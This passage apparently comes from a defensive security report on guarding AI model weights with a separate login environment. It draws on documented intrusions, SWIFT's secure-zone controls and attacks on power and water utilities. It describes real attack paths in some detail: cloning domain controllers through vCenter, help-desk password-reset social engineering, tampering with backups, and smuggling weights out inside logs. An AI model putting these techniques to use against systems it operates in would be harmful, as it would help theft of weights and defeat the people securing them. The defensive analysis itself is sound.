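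RAND's SL5 ban on recovering lost keys also covers any alternative way to reach the weights. It protects against an attacker who can bribe or threaten the card office's staff, as a capable state might. A company could still issue a researcher a new card with a new key, after the same checks as for her first. The ban matters much more for the key that decrypts the weights, because the encrypted files are useless if the company loses every copy.

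How likely this is depends on how the company holds the key. Suppose each device that holds all or part of the key has a 2 percent chance of being lost or broken in a year, and the company replaces no devices until the year ends.

| How the company holds the decryption key | Yearly chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|
| One device | 2% |
| Two parts, both needed | 4.0% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.008% |
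| The same five shares, with a 0.1% chance of one event destroying at least three | 0.11% |

Splitting the key into two parts makes theft harder but doubles the risk of lockout. It also lets one angry employee destroy the model by throwing away a device. With five shares, permanent loss is very unlikely unless something destroys several at once, such as a fire or a fault common to all the devices. The custodians should therefore keep their shares in different buildings, on devices from more than one manufacturer.

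For a model that cost $200 million to train, about what RAND cites for Gemini Ultra, a 4 percent yearly risk of having to retrain it costs roughly $8 million a year on average. A 0.11 percent risk costs about $220,000. These figures leave out the months of delay while the company trains a replacement, which could matter more than the money. Still, the company can recover by training the model again, which it couldn't do if the weights were stolen.

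If a custodian loses a share, three others could use theirs to create a new set of five inside a hardware security module. Once those three destroy their old shares, the lost one is useless to anyone who finds it. This seems consistent with the purpose of RAND's ban, because it requires three people who could already use the key together and doesn't make an attack easier.

The ban makes less sense for a company still working towards SL3, whose staff may never have run a key ceremony. Its staff are probably more likely to lose shares through carelessness than to face a state that bribes the card office. Such a company could first try the scheme on an older model that it could do without.

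## Which shared management tools bypass the separation?

A company can give the weight environment its own directory, smart cards and card office and still leave a way in through the tools its IT staff use to manage computers. These tools need broad privileges to install software, take backups and run virtual machines. If one server backs up both the corporate and weight environments, an intruder in the corporate directory may be able to take over the weight environment's identity provider without logging in to it.

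### Whoever controls a machine controls the identities on it

If the weight environment's identity provider runs on a single server, anyone who can use a management tool to run code on that server can do whatever the identity provider does. They can have the provider's hardware security module sign a token for any researcher, or change the provider's software so that it stops checking cards.

Copying the server is less likely to be noticed, and a thief can search the copy for secrets at leisure. In Active Directory, the database includes the secret used to issue tickets, so a thief with a copy can issue his own. A signing key inside a hardware security module is safer because it isn't on the disk.

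The ability to restore a server from backup is an easily overlooked way around the separation. Restoring an old backup brings back accounts that have since been closed and security flaws that have since been patched. An intruder who can alter the backup before it is restored can also add an administrator account.

None of these methods needs an account in the weight environment's directory, so an audit of its accounts would find nothing wrong. Under the clean source principle, each tool must be as trustworthy as the identity provider it manages. The table lists the main tools and the logins that usually control them, although this varies by company.

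| Tool | What its administrators can do | How they usually sign in |
|---|---|---|
| Software deployment and device management | Install programs on managed machines, change their settings or erase them | Corporate directory or cloud account |
| Virtualisation hosts | Start, stop, copy and alter every virtual machine | Membership of a corporate directory group |
| Backup | Read and replace everything on the machines they back up | Membership of a corporate directory group |
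| Endpoint security agents | Watch each machine and, with many products, run commands on it | Corporate single sign-on |
| Code deployment pipelines | Build and install the company's own software | Single sign-on to the code repository |
| Secrets managers | Read the passwords and keys that programs and administrators use | Corporate single sign-on |
| Remote-access gateways | Decide who can connect from outside, and sometimes read the traffic | Corporate single sign-on |

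### Device management

Many companies use Microsoft's Configuration Manager to install software on their Windows machines. *Misconfiguration Manager* (Michael, 2024) introduced a public catalogue of ways to attack and defend the product. A month later, SpecterOps' *Rooting out Risky SCCM Configs with Misconfiguration Manager* (2024) reported that attackers could completely take over one default arrangement, in which the product's database is on a separate server. Such attacks often lead directly to control of the domain, according to the abstract of TROOPERS's *Misconfiguration Manager*.

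SpecterOps' *New knowledge base compiles Microsoft Configuration Manager attack techniques* describes misconfigurations of the product as rampant. The knowledge base draws partly on tests that companies hired SpecterOps to run on their defences, so it is better evidence that many companies are exposed than that criminals often exploit these misconfigurations.

Attackers probably abused device management tools when they disrupted the medical technology company Stryker worldwide on 11 March 2026. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* reports an unnamed source's claim that the attackers took over an administrator's account in Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing devices, and used it to create a Global Administrator. SOCRadar repeats a figure of nearly 80,000 devices wiped in three hours. Companies normally use remote wiping to protect the data on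 lost laptops.

These details remain uncertain. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm an attack on its internal Microsoft environment and mention a malicious file that the intruder used to run commands and hide activity. In June, *What the Stryker cyberattack teaches us* (Pomaranski and Human, 2026) said that nobody had confirmed whether Intune started the wipes. But a week after the attack, CISA (2026) cited the attack when urging US organisations to secure their device-management systems. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to that alert, which makes the reported route through Intune plausible.

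Stryker says products it hosts on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working, including one that uses Microsoft's Entra ID for logins. It also maintains some products through systems and connections isolated from the affected environment, and the attack did not disrupt those either. This is some evidence for keeping management tools separate, although the attackers may never have tried to reach these products.

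CISA advises companies to require a second administrator's approval for wiping devices or changing the scripts that run on them. Like any two-person approval, this protects against one stolen account but not against the takeover of a login system that both administrators use.

### Virtualisation hosts and backup servers

A virtualisation host is a physical machine that runs many virtual ones. Companies that use VMware's software typically manage all their hosts from one server, vCenter. *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025), by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes how a criminal group used vCenter to copy the directory through the virtualisation layer. Mandiant calls the group UNC3944, which overlaps with Scattered Spider.

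The intruders phoned a help desk and got an employee's password reset. They searched the company's internal documents for the names of its VMware administrators, then phoned again, posing as one of them, to get that administrator's password reset. vCenter accepted corporate Active Directory logins, often without a second factor, so they now controlled the virtual machines. They switched off a domain controller, attached its disk to a forgotten virtual machine and copied the directory database. Security software on the domain controller couldn't record the theft because the machine was off.

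Mandiant says this kind of attack makes administrative tiers "completely ineffective". Rules about where tier 0 administrators may log in don't help if host administrators can copy a tier 0 machine's disk. The whole attack can take a few hours.

The group next deleted the backups to make it harder for victims to recover without paying. To get access, it either used a domain administrator's login or added its own account to the directory group that ran the backup server. A thief who wanted weights would read the backups instead. A backup of the identity provider may contain nearly everything an intruder would get by copying the live server.

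Spies have used similar methods. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how intruders used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hidden access to a machine, against technology companies, law firms and other organisations. In at least two cases, they used vCenter to clone important servers such as domain controllers, single sign-on identity providers and secrets vaults. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside them never ran. In one example, the intruders copied a domain controller in less than five minutes and deleted the clone within half an hour of beginning the copy.

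The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Google suspects groups linked to China. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written jointly with the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, attributes the use of BRICKSTORM to Chinese state-sponsored actors.

Neither of Google's 2025 reports describes a company that kept a second identity provider on shared hosts. But cloning works on any virtual machine, whichever directory its users belong to, so separate accounts and signing keys alone would not have prevented it. Carrera (2026), in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, attributes the intrusions to weak architecture and identity design, not to flaws in the vendors' products, and therefore advises companies to consider the hosts as sensitive as the most sensitive machine running on them.

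### Agents, pipelines, secrets and gateways

An endpoint security agent watches a machine for attacks and reports to a central console. It usually runs with the highest privileges so that it can monitor the whole machine. Many products also let an analyst run commands on the machine during an investigation. If the second identity provider runs such an agent and analysts reach the console through corporate single sign-on, an intruder who controls that login can run commands on it.

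A code deployment pipeline builds software from a repository and installs it. If the gateway's code comes from the corporate repository, someone who can change that code could make the gateway accept credentials from an extra issuer. Having a second engineer review changes helps only if an intruder can't also sign in as the reviewer.

A single password stored in a secrets manager can connect the two identity systems. At one organisation, the BRICKSTORM intruders repeatedly reached a server that ran a secrets manager, and Yoder and colleagues found signs that the intruders had automatically extracted every credential in it. In another instance, the intruders logged in to a machine with credentials from a password vault they had already opened. If the corporate vault holds an emergency password for the weight environment, intruders who open the vault could use that password to log in to the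 weight environment.

Remote-access gateways handle administrators' logins. The BRICKSTORM intruders favoured this kind of equipment, and probably used it to capture the valid logins with which they reached vCenter. If the administrators had signed in with hardware keys, there would have been no reusable password to capture. But if a gateway decrypts the traffic, an intruder who controls it can still interfere with a session after the researcher has signed in.

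### Mapping the control paths

A company can look for these routes by mapping its accounts, machines and tools, and drawing an arrow from one to another if anyone who controls the first can take over the second. An arrow might represent the right to reset a password, a nightly backup job or an agent that accepts commands. If any chain of arrows, however long, leads from a corporate account to the weight environment, the separation has failed.

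To search the map, staff start with one corporate account and mark every node it can take over. They then mark every node that those nodes can take over, and continue until they find no new ones. If they have marked any part of the weight environment, the separation has failed. They should repeat the search for each type of corporate account, including those of ordinary employees.

The map's arrows show which systems can control others, not how traffic flows, as in a network diagram. A server that accepts software from the corporate side gives that side control, even if the two exchange a file only once a month, while a server that only sends logs there does not.

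A thousand nodes can have nearly a million possible arrows between them, so companies use software such as SpecterOps' BloodHound to search them. SpecterOps' *Introducing ConfigManBearPig, a BloodHound OpenGraph Collector for SCCM* (2026) describes an add-on for Configuration Manager that adds five kinds of node and 20 kinds of arrow. Running from an unprivileged account, the add-on can find all but one of the catalogue's known ways to take over a hierarchy, so an intruder with an employee's login could draw much of the same map.

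### Two separate logins and one backup server

Suppose a company has a corporate directory and a second identity provider that share no accounts, keys or administrators, and the gateway to the model weights rejects corporate tokens. A map of this setup has six nodes: a corporate administrator's account, the corporate directory, a backup server, the second identity provider, the gateway and the storage that holds the weights.

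| Arrow | Why it exists | Could the company remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's account → corporate directory | Somebody has to run the directory | No |
| Corporate directory → backup server | The backup staff sign in with corporate accounts | Yes |
| Backup server → second identity provider | The server backs up the provider every night and can restore it | Yes |
| Second identity provider → gateway | The gateway accepts the provider's tokens | No |
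| Gateway → weights | The gateway gives researchers access | No |

The search marks the corporate directory first, then the backup server, the second identity provider, the gateway and finally the weights. The corporate administrator can therefore reach the weights in five steps. He adds himself to the group that runs the backup server, restores the second identity provider with an account for himself added, and signs in.

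The company could close this path into the backup server by giving staff separate logins for it. But the server would still connect to every corporate machine it backs up, and an intruder on one of them might exploit a flaw in the backup software. Giving the weight environment its own backup server is safer, but moving that server onto the corporate virtualisation hosts later would reopen a path through those hosts.

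Each additional shared tool raises the chance that an intruder can cross the separation. Suppose that each one gives him an independent 20 percent chance of crossing, the figure the earlier example used for all routes together. Five such tools would give him a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, chance. A gateway that relied on the second login alone would then have a yearly risk of 5.3 percent, slightly worse than plain federation at 5 percent. If the gateway required both logins, the risk would be about 3.4 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

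A map can include only the arrows its makers know about. SpecterOps' *Misconfiguration Manager* (2025) reports that researchers found new attack paths in Configuration Manager during the catalogue's first year, so a map that showed no path in 2024 might have shown one in 2025. Yoder and colleagues also note that companies often keep poor records of network appliances, so a map may leave some of them out. Software will not find a help-desk agent who can be talked into a reset, so somebody has to add the agent to the map by hand.

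### What each remedy leaves open

The most direct remedy is to give the weight environment its own tools. Mandiant recommends running domain controllers, backup servers and similar systems on a separate group of hosts with stricter access, and using backup system credentials that don't depend on the corporate directory. A small weight environment can also leave some tools out. For example, if the identity provider runs directly on a physical server, an attacker has no virtualisation host to take over. Duplicate tools cost money and take staff time, and they only help if their administrators and the computers they work from are separate from those for the corporate tools.

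The management tools for the separate identity systems may also come from the same supplier. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes an attack through ConnectWise, which sells remote-management software. The attackers used an AI agent to speed up their work and then abused application credentials in Microsoft 365 environments. If two identity systems each ran their own copy of one supplier's product, an attack like this could compromise both copies.

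Where the company does need virtual machines, Carrera recommends encrypting the sensitive ones with keys from a separate key server. A thief who clones the disk then can't read it. The weight environment's own staff should run the key server, because otherwise the people who can copy the disk may also be able to get the key. Encryption doesn't stop an intruder from switching the machine off or deleting it.

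Updates are harder to separate because they have to come from outside the weight environment. A machine inside the environment can fetch them from a short list of addresses, check the supplier's signature and hold them for testing, so corporate IT has no way to push software in. Carrera suggests limiting vCenter's internet access to two addresses belonging to VMware's update service. A malicious update with a valid signature would still get through, as the malicious code in SolarWinds's Orion did. Waiting two weeks before installing wouldn't have helped, since the intruders were active for about nine months before anyone exposed them.

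Administrators of the weight environment also need dedicated workstations. Carrera recommends blocking all network connections to vCenter's administration pages except those from such machines, so that a stolen password is useless on an office laptop. Attackers are then likely to target the workstations. If the corporate Intune service manages them, an attacker who controls Intune can still reach vCenter by first taking over a workstation. A dishonest administrator can also misuse her own workstation.

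Logs can leave through a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in one direction only. The corporate security team can then read the logs but can't send anything back. An intruder already inside could hide pieces of the weights in the logs. RAND advises assuming a tenfold reduction in size, so the useful part of a one-terabyte model would be 100 gigabytes. If the link carries 1 gigabyte a day, an intruder who could use all of it would need 100 days, much less than the 393 that the BRICKSTORM intruders had on average. At 0.1 gigabytes a day he would need 1,000 days, so the company should keep the link slow and investigate any unexplained rise in its traffic.

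### Would the security team see less?

The strongest practical argument for shared tools is that intruders often move through several systems. A password reset at the help desk, a new member in a directory group and an unusual login to vCenter might each look harmless alone. Mandiant recommends collecting the logs from these systems in one place so that analysts can connect the events. A separate weight environment with its own logs and small staff could end up unmonitored.

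The BRICKSTORM intrusions support this objection, because a neglected second environment would be a good target for the same intruders. They deliberately chose appliances that couldn't run security agents and that companies often left out of central logging. In many cases they stayed longer than the company kept its logs, so investigators couldn't work out how they had got in.

However, a shared agent would not have helped much on vCenter and VMware's hosts, which can't run ordinary agents. Logs would have helped, and analysts can read them without controlling the machines that produced them. The weight environment can send copies of its login records, backup jobs and virtual machine events to the central team while keeping the tools that run commands to itself. It should also keep its own copies for well over 393 days.

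Some attacks are easier to spot in a small environment with few tools. Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress found attackers using legitimate remote-management software in 45 percent of the incidents it recorded on computers in the first quarter of 2026. An intruder's copy can behave exactly like the one the IT department approved. In a weight environment that uses no such software, any copy is a reason to investigate. Similarly, staff should clone the identity provider only during planned work, so the central team can treat any other cloning as an attack.

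Without a shared agent, an analyst on the central team who sees something suspicious can't disconnect the machine herself. She has to phone someone in the weight environment, and an intruder as fast as UNC3944 may finish within hours. The company therefore needs someone on call who can get to the machines quickly. It could also give the central team a switch that cuts the weight environment's outside connections and does nothing else. An intruder who reached the switch could stop the researchers' work but couldn't use it to take the weights.

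## What happened when banks had to isolate their SWIFT systems?

Banks provide a much larger trial of isolation than the red forest. In April 2017, SWIFT, which runs the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, introduced security controls for every organisation on the network. The first control is to put the computers that connect to SWIFT in a "secure zone", apart from the bank's office network. Intruders had been getting from office networks to those computers, most famously at Bangladesh's central bank.

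### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, intruders sent 35 false payment instructions from Bangladesh Bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank had an account. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018) attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking team and announces charges against one alleged member, Park Jin Hyok.

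Eastern Mirror's *US charges N Korean programmer with WannaCry, other massive cyberattacks* summarises prosecutors' account of the theft. The intruders got into the bank's network with spear-phishing, which is email written to deceive particular people. They then reached the terminals that connected to SWIFT and sent messages that passed its authentication. The messages used the bank's own credentials, so they looked genuine to New York, much as the SolarWinds intruders' forged tokens looked genuine to cloud services.

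The 35 instructions came to about $951 million. The New York Fed carried out five of them, sending $81 million to the Philippines and $20 million to Sri Lanka. It blocked the other 30, worth $850 million, after a misspelling in one instruction raised suspicion. By 2025, Bangladesh had recovered only $15 million of the $81 million.

A spelling mistake saved Bangladesh Bank far more money than its own defences did. Staff at another institution noticed the mistake, and controlling Bangladesh Bank's terminals gave the intruders no influence there.

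None of this shows that the office computers and the SWIFT terminals shared a directory. An intruder on an office network can also capture a SWIFT operator's password as she types it, and a separate directory would still accept it. The theft is a good argument for isolating the terminals but a weaker one for giving them their own identity provider.

### What SWIFT told banks to build

When SWIFT announced its Customer Security Programme, it said the frauds had happened in customers' local environments and that nobody had compromised its own network, software or core messaging services, according to FF News' *Customer Security Programme Released by Swift*. To solve the problem, SWIFT therefore had to change how its customers ran their systems.

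The secure zone contains the messaging software, the hardware security module and any computers that staff use only for SWIFT. A firewall blocks every connection that the bank has not explicitly authorised. SECURITM's *a) Overall design goals for implementing environment separation*, which reproduces part of the 2022 edition of the controls, says that permitted traffic is generally limited to payment data, operator logins, and outgoing logs and backups.

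Inside the zone, staff may use administrator accounts only for jobs such as installing software, maintenance and emergencies, and must otherwise work from accounts with fewer rights. The bank must also control internet access from the zone and from every operator's computer, including ordinary office PCs. Both requirements were still in the 2025 edition, as quoted in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026).

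SECURITM's *d) Access to the secure zone systems* lists three ways an operator can enter the zone. She can use a dedicated computer inside it. She can connect from her office PC to a jump server, a locked-down machine through which all her work in the zone passes. Or she can use a web page hosted in the zone, which must not let her administer the operating system.

The second and third options break the clean source principle because they make the zone depend on an office PC. SWIFT presumably accepted this because many banks would have found dedicated computers too expensive or inconvenient.

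SWIFT also lets a bank decide how large the zone is. The bank can build a zone for SWIFT alone or expand an existing production environment to include its SWIFT systems. A large zone is cheaper, but the systems inside it are allowed to communicate freely, so a break-in at any of them threatens the payment terminals.

### Can the zone share the office login?

The 2022 edition covers this in two controls. Control 1.1 is mandatory for banks that run their own SWIFT infrastructure. As far as possible, they must not store or use passwords for the zone anywhere outside it, except in encrypted backups. Administrators of the firewalls around the zone can't rely on the office login either, which matters because an intruder who can change the firewall's rules can let himself into the zone.

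Control 1.5 covers banks that connect through a "customer connector", such as software that passes payment files to a service provider. SECURITM's *Control Definition* describes the control as almost a copy of control 1.1 and lists a compromise of the company-wide login system among the risks. Its guidance says that systems in the zone "use a separate authentication system from the general enterprise authentication service". For example, they belong to the zone's own directory, not the corporate one.

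The two controls together allow the following arrangements:

| Where the login service runs | Does the 2022 guidance allow it? |
|---|---|
| Inside the SWIFT zone | Yes |
| In another secure zone with similar controls | Yes |
| On the office network, only filtering connections at the boundary | Yes, if a separate login inside the zone decides who gets access |
| On the office network, deciding access by itself | Only as an alternative under control 1.5, with many extra defences |

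The last row is for banks with mature security programmes. The suggested extra defences include one-way trusts, strict limits on administrators and constant monitoring. The bank must also ensure that a compromise of any shared directory outside the zone would not compromise the systems inside. This is very hard if access depends on the directory alone. To meet this condition, a bank will need another check inside the zone, as in the third row.

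Control 1.5 was only advisory in 2022, though SWIFT expected to make it mandatory in the next edition. By 2025 it was mandatory for one of SWIFT's five user types, A4, according to Bottomline's *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)*. A4 users are typically organisations whose own software sends payment data automatically through a connector. The 2026 edition extends the protection to simpler connectors on the client side, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*.

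However, not every suggestion in a mandatory control's guidance is a strict rule. The 2025 statements of both controls require a separated zone and don't mention directories. The Secure Controls Framework compares control 1.1 with a rule in its own catalogue that would give a zone its own directory and other IT services. It scores the overlap at 5, compared with 10 for its closest matches. So SWIFT requires isolation and treats a separate login system as the normal way to achieve it, but leaves room for exceptions.

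### How SWIFT checks compliance

Every user must submit an attestation between July and December each year, declaring how far it complies with the mandatory controls. New users must submit one before they go live on the network, according to SWIFT's *Attest to increase community transparency*.

SWIFT publishes each new edition of its security controls a year before it takes effect and introduces new controls as advisory, as SWIFT's *Understand Controls* describes. Banks get up to 18 months to prepare. The list began with 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls. By 2026 it had 26 mandatory and six advisory controls, according to Deloitte's *Swift CSP compliance*.

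At first, banks assessed themselves with a questionnaire. SWIFT later required an independent assessment, although the assessors can still be bank staff from a separate function such as internal audit. BDO, which sells these assessments, says the testing is less strict than in an audit, and that a bank can sometimes reuse the previous year's result. An assessor who confirms that a separate directory exists may therefore miss a backup server or forgotten application that connects it to the office network.

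If a bank admits that it falls short of SWIFT's requirements, SWIFT informs the bank's financial supervisor and shows the result to the bank's counterparties, the institutions with which it exchanges payments. SWIFT does not expel the bank for this admission. A bank that refuses to submit any attestation breaches its contract.

SWIFT reported that 89 percent of its customers had attested to their level of compliance by the first deadline, 31 December 2017, and that these customers sent more than 99 percent of the messages on its main messaging service. The 89 percent counts customers whatever level they reported, so it doesn't show how many had a working secure zone.

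The share of messages is also a poor guide to the risk of theft. The 11 percent of customers that didn't attest sent less than 1 percent of the messages, but the thieves at Bangladesh Bank needed only 35 messages. A small bank with poorly maintained computers could be as useful to thieves as a large one, provided it had access to enough money. SWIFT now describes its attestation and compliance rates as "solid", which is harder to check than a percentage.

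### Did the controls reduce thefts?

Attacks continued after the programme began. US prosecutors allege that the group behind the Bangladesh theft tried to break into several other banks between 2015 and 2018, and sometimes succeeded. The targets included banks in Vietnam, the Philippines and Africa, according to Finextra's *US charges North Korean over Bangladesh Bank hack*. Prosecutors say the group tried to steal at least $1 billion in these attacks. In a later US Department of Justice announcement, *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted*, a Secret Service official still listed "digital bank heists" among the hackers' crimes.

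These cases are weak evidence against the controls. Some of the attacks came before the first deadline, and the dates alone don't show whether a bank attacked in 2018 had finished its secure zone. Attestation rates are equally weak evidence in favour, because they measure what banks declared rather than what thieves stole. A proper test would compare successful and failed break-ins at banks that had isolated their SWIFT systems with those at similar banks that hadn't.

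Even a clear fall in thefts after 2017 could have several causes. Banks may have become better at screening payments and quicker to recall them, and either change would reduce losses without keeping attackers off the terminals. SWIFT's own controls include some screening, such as a requirement that banks keep payments within expected limits. Because the programme introduced many controls together, overall results can't show how much the secure zone contributed, let alone the separate directory within it.

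Banks that complied early were probably already better protected, which would make the controls look more effective than they were. Thieves may also have moved to easier targets, such as the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The controls deserve some credit if North Korea's hackers turned from banks to cryptocurrency partly because SWIFT's controls made banks harder to rob, but much less if they did so because cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse.

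The programme's past results may also be a poor guide to attacks that use frontier AI. BDO reports that SWIFT has added no controls specifically for such attacks, but expects banks to implement the existing ones more urgently because they will have less time to detect and contain an intruder.

### What carries over to model weights

The most useful part of SWIFT's design for an AI company is the third arrangement in the table, in which the corporate login can filter connections at the edge of the weight environment, but a separate login inside must control access. This is close to requiring both logins, the option with the lowest risk in the earlier worked example.

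An AI company should be stricter than SWIFT in three ways. It should not let researchers reach readable weights from office laptops. It should not put the weights in a large production zone where hundreds of engineers share one directory. And it should keep even encrypted backups inside the protected environment where possible.

AI companies have an advantage over banks because model weights are far larger than payment instructions. The Bangladesh Bank thieves could have sent all 35 of their instructions over a very slow connection. But a hardware limit on outgoing data, like the one RAND suggests, can delay someone stealing weights even after they have got past every login.

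In most other respects, weights are harder to protect. A bank can see from its balance that money is missing, but a company whose weights have been copied still has the originals and may not notice the theft. The bank can also ask other banks to freeze or return the money, although Bangladesh recovered less than a fifth of what reached the Philippines. A company can't recover stolen weights, because the thief can always keep another copy.

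The New York Fed's role is also difficult to reproduce, because a payment has to pass through an institution that can refuse it, while a stolen file goes straight to the thief. An AI company would have to create its own equivalent, such as a separate team that enforces the fixed list of permitted destinations with equipment that accepts neither login. A payment can sometimes be recalled after it is sent, but this check has to work before the first complete copy leaves.

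Research is also less predictable than payments. A bank can limit the amount and recipient of a payment and investigate anything outside those limits. A researcher may have good reasons to run an experiment that nobody has run before, so similar limits would either interrupt her often or miss a thief who imitates her. An AI company can more easily limit the copying of weights than everything researchers do with a model.

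No organization has the power over AI companies that SWIFT has over its members. Banks need access to the network, so SWIFT could make attestation a condition of joining. Banks also have a reason to read each other's attestations, because they act on messages that might come from intruders in a careless bank's systems. An AI company can train and use a model without joining any shared network, and its competitors don't rely on its logins, so no counterparty can make it disclose whether it keeps its weights behind its office login. Governments could impose similar duties by law, but they would have to create the inspections and penalties themselves.

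## Have separate domains protected industrial control systems?

Power companies and water utilities also try to separate their most sensitive computers from the office network. Investigators have published detailed accounts of attacks in which shared or badly chosen logins let intruders reach those computers. There is much less evidence that a separate directory keeps intruders out, because none of these accounts describes a plant with one.

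Industrial control systems are a kind of operational technology (OT), which NIST defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. OT includes the controllers that run turbines and pumps, as well as building automation and door locks, so an AI company's datacentres contain plenty of it. The third revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) expanded the guide's scope from industrial control systems to all OT.

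### A buffer between office and plant

Plants commonly put a buffer network between the office and the control systems. As in SWIFT's secure zones, an engineer at her desk can reach the control computer through a jump server in the buffer. Readings from the plant go to another server in the buffer, where office staff can view them without connecting to the plant.

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, tells operators to refuse all connections to the plant network by default and to route any necessary ones through a closely monitored intermediary, such as a jump server.

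A buffer limits which machines can connect, but not which logins the jump server accepts. If the server accepts office logins, an intruder who controls the office directory can sign in as the engineer and take the same route. In its 2016 alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, therefore advised plants to use different authentication systems on the two networks. The alert describes business networks as "generally weaker and more chaotic".

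Other advice is less demanding. *Protect* (2024), a checklist for water and wastewater utilities, recommends that each user have separate usernames and passwords for the office network and the plant. A utility could do this with two accounts in one directory, which would not give the plant its own identity system. CISA's 2024 advisory tells companies to identify which trusts between domains the business needs and to restrict those, which allows some trusts to remain.

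Microsoft notes that isolated control segments typically don't have their own Active Directory. An intruder in the office network then has no trust relationship to exploit, but the accounts are on the individual devices. Somebody has to change each password by hand, and there is no central list of the accounts or who still uses them.

### Ukraine: valid logins over remote access

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state, according to an update to CISA's public alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

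The attackers used valid logins to connect through the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), which give remote users access to the internal network. In most cases they took over dispatchers' workstations with remote-control tools that the companies had installed, then opened the circuit breakers. The dispatchers could watch this on their screens, but their keyboards and mice no longer worked. ICS-CERT counted more than 50 affected substations, while Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* gives 30.

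Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* reports that the VPN links between the office and control networks apparently did not require a second factor. If so, a stolen password would have been enough to get from one network to the other.

How the attackers got the logins remains unknown. They had sent phishing emails to the companies for months, but ICS-CERT could not connect those emails to the outage. They also created some accounts themselves. At one company, they began by adding privileged accounts to the domain, and ICS-CERT thinks monitoring would have exposed this weeks before the attack.

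The US team interviewed staff at six organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. The case therefore shows that valid logins and remote access were enough to cause a blackout, but it does not show that the logins came from an office directory.

ICS-CERT also reports that only one of the six organisations followed its recommended practices for monitoring control networks, and that this one had no outage. This is very weak evidence for monitoring, because three of the six had no outage, and an organisation chosen at random would have had a 50 percent chance of being one of them. Some of those three were also not in the power sector.

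### Volt Typhoon: the directory as a route to the plant

US agencies confirmed in a 2024 advisory that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into "multiple" US communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies believe the group is preparing to disrupt those organisations in a future crisis, but they report no outages.

The group typically enters through a flaw in a firewall or another device on the edge of the network. It then gets an administrator's login, reaches a domain controller and copies the Active Directory database. The copy includes hashes of everyone's passwords, which the group probably cracks on its own computers, where the victim can't see the attempts.

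How much a stolen directory database helps the attackers in the plant depends on which systems there use the directory. In some cases, it gave them logins that would have worked on plant systems. They also tried manufacturers' default passwords on plant machines joined to the victim's domain. In one confirmed case, they moved into a control system and could have reached a second.

At a water utility, the group spent nine months moving between servers, including the vCenter server, which manages virtual machines and was next to the plant's systems. The group listed the connections that administrators had saved there, which included water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. CISA and its partners conclude that the group potentially had access to all of them. A separate plant directory would have helped only if the utility had also kept this server, and any logins stored on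 it, off the office network.

Separation could also reduce the number of accounts that need resetting after a break-in. The advisory tells victims to assume the whole domain is compromised and to reset every account within the trust boundary of each compromised account. If the plant had its own directory that did not trust the office's, the resets could stop at the office, provided investigators found no intruder on the plant side.

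### Poland: passwords on the devices themselves

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at Polish energy sites and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity, and the plant kept supplying heat.

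Each farm had a single device that was both its firewall and VPN gateway. It accepted logins from the internet without a second factor, using accounts stored on the device itself. CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen login may have given access to many of them. The attackers erased the devices afterwards, which destroyed most of the evidence of how they got in.

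Many farms had divided their networks into segments, but this did not help because the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the segmentation. They probably used those rights to find an account with access to every segment. Even without such an account, they could have rewritten the device's rules. In RAND's terms, the login and the segments were one layer, because compromising that device defeated both.

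Inside the farms, the attackers used default passwords to log in to controllers, then made the controllers unusable by corrupting or deleting their software. They also attacked the Windows computers that show operators the state of the site. These computers had a local administrator account whose password had not changed since installation, and the attackers already knew it.

On some of these computers, the administrator account had a different password. CERT Polska found failed attempts to break it, and those computers were undamaged. This is the clearest case here of separate credentials limiting an attack, because the attackers and the type of computer were the same as where the damage occurred, and the failed attempts show that the password stopped them. However, CERT Polska does not say how many computers were protected this way, and a unique password on one computer is a far smaller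 measure than a separate directory.

The large heat plant relied on a shared domain. The attackers entered through VPN accounts that had no second factor. Some users' VPN pages contained shortcuts with stored logins, which opened a jump server without another password. From there the attackers reached the domain controllers, took privileged accounts and could move freely through the organisation's systems.

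They then used Group Policy, the directory's feature for changing settings on many machines at once, to distribute a program that overwrites files. The program had started on more than 100 machines when an endpoint security agent detected changes to its decoy files and stopped it.

A security tool, rather than separation, saved the plant's data. This kind of detection would be less useful against the theft of weights, because copying a file does not change it. Months before the attack, the plant's security agent had detected a probable attempt to steal logins, but somebody copied the whole directory database in July. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible.

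### A way in through the grid operator's network

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached it from one of the wind farms:

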